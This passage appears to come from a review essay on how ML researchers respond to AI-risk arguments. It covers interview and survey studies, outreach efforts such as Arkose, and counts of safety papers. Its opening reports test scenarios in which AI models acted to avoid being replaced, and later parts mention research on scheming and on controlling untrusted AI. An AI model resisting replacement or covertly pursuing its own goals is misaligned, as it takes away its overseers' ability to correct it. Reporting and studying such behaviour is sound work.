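This is close to the kind of example the sceptics asked for, and it bears most directly on the instrumental incentives argument, because the models acted to avoid being replaced. But the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and reported that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Gates's follow-up took place three years earlier, so it can't show whether evidence like this would have changed the participants' minds.

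### Who was more sympathetic

People who expected AGI to arrive eventually were more likely to accept each argument. The correlations were modest (about 0.28 for the alignment problem and 0.27 for instrumental incentives), but they make sense, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to worry about what it would do. Most people who accepted the arguments expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected at least one argument.

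Of the 21 people who consistently denied that AGI would happen, only five have a recorded answer on whether they were interested in alignment research, and none of those five expressed an interest.

Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments (Spearman's rho = −0.37, n = 67, p = 0.002). Rho measures how closely two rankings agree, and it is negative here because top-ranked universities have the lowest rank numbers. People who accepted both arguments tended to have higher h-indexes. These results are at odds with the idea that only marginal researchers take the arguments seriously.

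However, Shermohammed and Gates did not correct for multiple comparisons. They tested about 370 pairs of background characteristics and answers in this part of the analysis, so about 18 would have fallen below p = 0.05 by chance if nothing were related, and 17 did. The university result had the lowest p-value, but with that many tests, chance alone would produce a result at least as strong about 0.7 times on average. The result therefore justifies little more than checking it in another sample.

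The results for subfields are even less reliable. Shermohammed and Gates classified participants in two ways, first by how they described their work in the interview and then by their websites and Google Scholar profiles. Among deep learning researchers, 55% rejected the alignment problem argument under the first classification and 35% under the second. The first classification counted only about ten people as deep learning researchers. Deep learning looks like one of the more sceptical subfields or one of the more sympathetic ones, depending on the classification.

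The results for some other subfields were more stable. About 60% of computer vision researchers rejected the alignment problem argument under either classification, compared with fewer than 20% of people working on near-term safety and related topics. But these groups were small too, and most of the transcript tagging was done by one person, who could see who the participants were and what else they had said. Gates helped and made occasional corrections, but did not check every tag.

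## What do the findings imply for building AI safety as an academic field?

Recruiters would probably gain more by offering ML researchers suitable problems to work on than by telling them that safety matters, because most already say it does. But nobody has shown that any kind of outreach turns many of them into safety researchers. Safety's share of papers at major AI conferences grew about thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025, although few of the safety papers are about catastrophic risks.

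### Advice from the interviews

Shermohammed and Gates mainly advised offering researchers concrete technical problems that suit their existing skills. Interviewees potentially interested in alignment often wanted to know what the field included and where it overlapped with their own work. Gates concluded that general philosophical arguments weren't enough, and that adding one alignment project is a much smaller step than overhauling a research programme.

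Specialists can list such problems. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts between December 2024 and March 2025 to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. All but one rated at least one area as both important for preventing severe harm and likely to advance measurably with $10 million over two years. This near-unanimity is unsurprising, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published on these subjects. A computer vision researcher new to the field might still not know where to start.

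Shermohammed and Gates also advised recruiters to discuss whether AGI will ever arrive, and to explain why the failings of current systems might not last. Of the 30 interviewees who said at some point that AGI would not happen, nine ended up estimating when it might, though four of them put it more than 200 years away. This advice dates from early 2023, and AI's progress since then has presumably persuaded some doubters.

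Many interviewees raised misuse by bad actors instead of misalignment, so recruiters should also distinguish the two. Shermohammed and Gates thought that an AI researcher with a strong technical background might be the best person to have these conversations. They inferred all this from the interviews and did not test different approaches on different people.

### What ML researchers like to read

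Gates tested reading materials in a late-2022 pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). About 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) read the same eight introductions to AI safety in a fixed order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

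The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's talk about the interviews came next, followed by Sam Bowman's article for researchers in natural language processing, then pieces by John Schulman, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last.

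Gates and Burns concluded that ML researchers prefer technical material written by other ML researchers for an ML audience. The readers' ratings only roughly fit this conclusion. A piece by Gates, who is not an ML researcher, ranked second, while one by Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, ranked sixth. There were also too few readers to tell whether they liked the top piece more than the second (average liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4).

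A bigger problem is that Gates and Burns did not ask whether the readings had changed anyone's mind. Commenters on the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Participants often complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They may have liked Steinhardt best partly because he left out the claims they found least plausible. One commenter guessed that a typical ML researcher would read the series and carry on as before.

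### Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to bring experienced ML professionals into safety research. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 of them, averaging 37 minutes. The staff introduced catastrophic risks, discussed research related to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs and sources of funding. Arkose stressed to professors that safety research can get into top conferences and attract grants.

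Immediately after their call with Arkose, 52% of people gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41% of everyone who had a call. There is much less evidence about what people did next. Arkose sent a follow-up form six months after each call, and had received 12 replies by the time it had completed 223 calls. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Those are good results if the 12 are typical, but people with something to report are more likely to reply.

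Only 2.3% of the professionals whom Arkose contacted responded, even though it tried to pick people who were likely to be interested. People can ignore a stranger's email without rejecting AI safety. Still, the gap between 2.3% and the 70% of ESPAI respondents who wanted more safety research illustrates how little effort it takes to express support in a survey.

Arkose closed in 2025 after failing to raise money from any of the major funders in this area. It had put the cost at about $1,000 per call. The funders gave little or no feedback, so the closure isn't good evidence that the calls didn't work.

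### Is unfamiliarity the obstacle?

If researchers are sceptical because they have never heard the arguments, explaining the arguments should help. To test this, Field surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed, between mid-2024 and early 2025. He asked how well they knew several concepts and whether they agreed with nine statements based on objections from 42 of Gates's interviews.

Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Another 21% knew it fairly well or better, but Field's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it. The alignment problem was better known, with 33% having never heard of it or having only heard the name. In autumn 2019, only 3% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents were completely unfamiliar with AI safety, so researchers seem to know the field's name much better than its ideas.

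| Statement in Field's survey | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
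| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

At least 19% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about. These views are compatible because AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI. But the 77% who agreed that researchers should be concerned include many people who would see no urgency in the problems that most alignment researchers study.

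Respondents who knew less about safety concepts were less concerned. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The correlations only weakly support this. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, could produce most of the correlation by themselves. They agreed much less than academics that the risks are overstated (an average of 1.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale). If they also scored about two points higher on familiarity, that alone would produce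 a correlation of nearly −0.2. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Gates's interviews are a better test because nearly all the participants heard the arguments explained. They still ended up divided, though many accepted the idea without having known the term "AI alignment". This suggests that unfamiliarity is an obstacle for some researchers, but that a lot of disagreement remains after they hear the arguments.

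Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, then asked about the nine statements again. Three were warnings about technology: the Russell piece that Gates and Burns had used, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that gives a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents found the Russell piece the most convincing. Their concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

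Gates and Field measured different things, so their results don't show that conversations work and readings don't. Gates asked people to judge whether the interview had affected them, and 51% of those who answered the follow-up reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Field compared people's answers before and after reading. Someone could honestly report a lasting effect without changing their answer on any of Field's statements. Field's texts also took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past them, or about 22 per text, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

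### What ML researchers publish

Publications are a better measure of researchers' behaviour than surveys. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. A similar count covering only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR put the share at 8.3% for 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place.

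Much of the growth came from outside the established safety community. In the three-conference count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The count misses some links, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

Stated support for AI safety rose mostly before summer 2022, but most of the growth in papers came after 2023. Conference papers typically take months to write and review, so many of those published in 2024 must have been started in the year after ChatGPT's release. The likelier explanation for the growth is that researchers suddenly had capable language models to study, more money and more interested students. Broad support may have made reviewers and departments more welcoming, but it did not produce many papers on its own.

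The total also depends heavily on how AI safety is defined. In 2019, 15% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents chose the highest level of familiarity with AI safety, which the questionnaire described as having worked on the topic. That is hard to reconcile with Silva's figure of 0.5% of papers a year later unless many respondents had a broader definition than Silva, who counted only research on highly capable systems and excluded general work on reliability. *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, also uses a broader definition. It counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one US author, and 646 from Carnegie Mellon University, more than from any other organisation. By that definition, AI safety is already largely an academic field.

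Funding for AI safety research is concentrated. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, and that most organisations in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, had committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that included universities. The field could shrink quickly if this donor changed its priorities.

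### Should AI safety rely on universities?

One reason to build AI safety in universities is the need for talent. Arkose considered the field short of researchers who combine strong ML credentials with a deep understanding of existential risk. Beginners are plentiful. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said that "academia is not hurting for students". People who can supervise beginners are probably scarcer, so a professor who takes up a safety problem may help the field more than one extra researcher would.

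Universities could also subject safety research to more criticism. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace how the community developed through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A summary of Ahmed's work by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a culture that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. A group like that needs outside critics, because its members may be too ready to accept evidence of the dangers that brought them together. Transformer cites researchers who see this risk in studies of scheming, which is when AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. They compare these studies to the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which researchers over-interpreted their evidence.

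Peer review would help only if it were good and fast enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in frontier AI. Overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. Universities also can't afford to train the most advanced models, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal said many researchers feel they must join a company to work on them. These objections are strongest for research that requires a frontier model, and for people who expect AGI within a few years. They matter less for theory, or for interpretability research on smaller models that anyone can download.

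In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad field. They worry that presenting AI safety as a project about existential risk excludes researchers who approach it differently, misleads the public about what it covers, and makes people who doubt predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and few papers dealt with the theoretical dangers of superintelligent agents.

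Their review shows that a lot of academic work falls under a broad definition of safety, but that result partly reflects how they searched. They looked for words such as "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and left out web forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. They also don't show that a broader field would make more progress on the risks that first motivated alignment research.

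Silva's figures suggest that dilution is a concern. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. This is a narrow measure of work on catastrophic risk. Adding scalable oversight and the theory of rational agents raises the share to about 8%, and some interpretability research also aims to reduce that risk. Growth has not brought much attention to present-day harms either. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and that share hardly changed as the field expanded.

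How much this matters depends on whether people need to think about existential risk to do useful alignment research, which Gates called "a pretty important crux". Someone who studies a language model's internal workings out of curiosity may develop a tool that later exposes a deceptive system. Other problems are unlikely to be solved by accident. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study rated evaluations of deception and scheming among the most promising research areas, though this result rests on only four ratings. Yet Silva found just 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception in six years of conferences. Recruiters who want universities to work on such problems will probably have to ask for that work specifically and help fund it.
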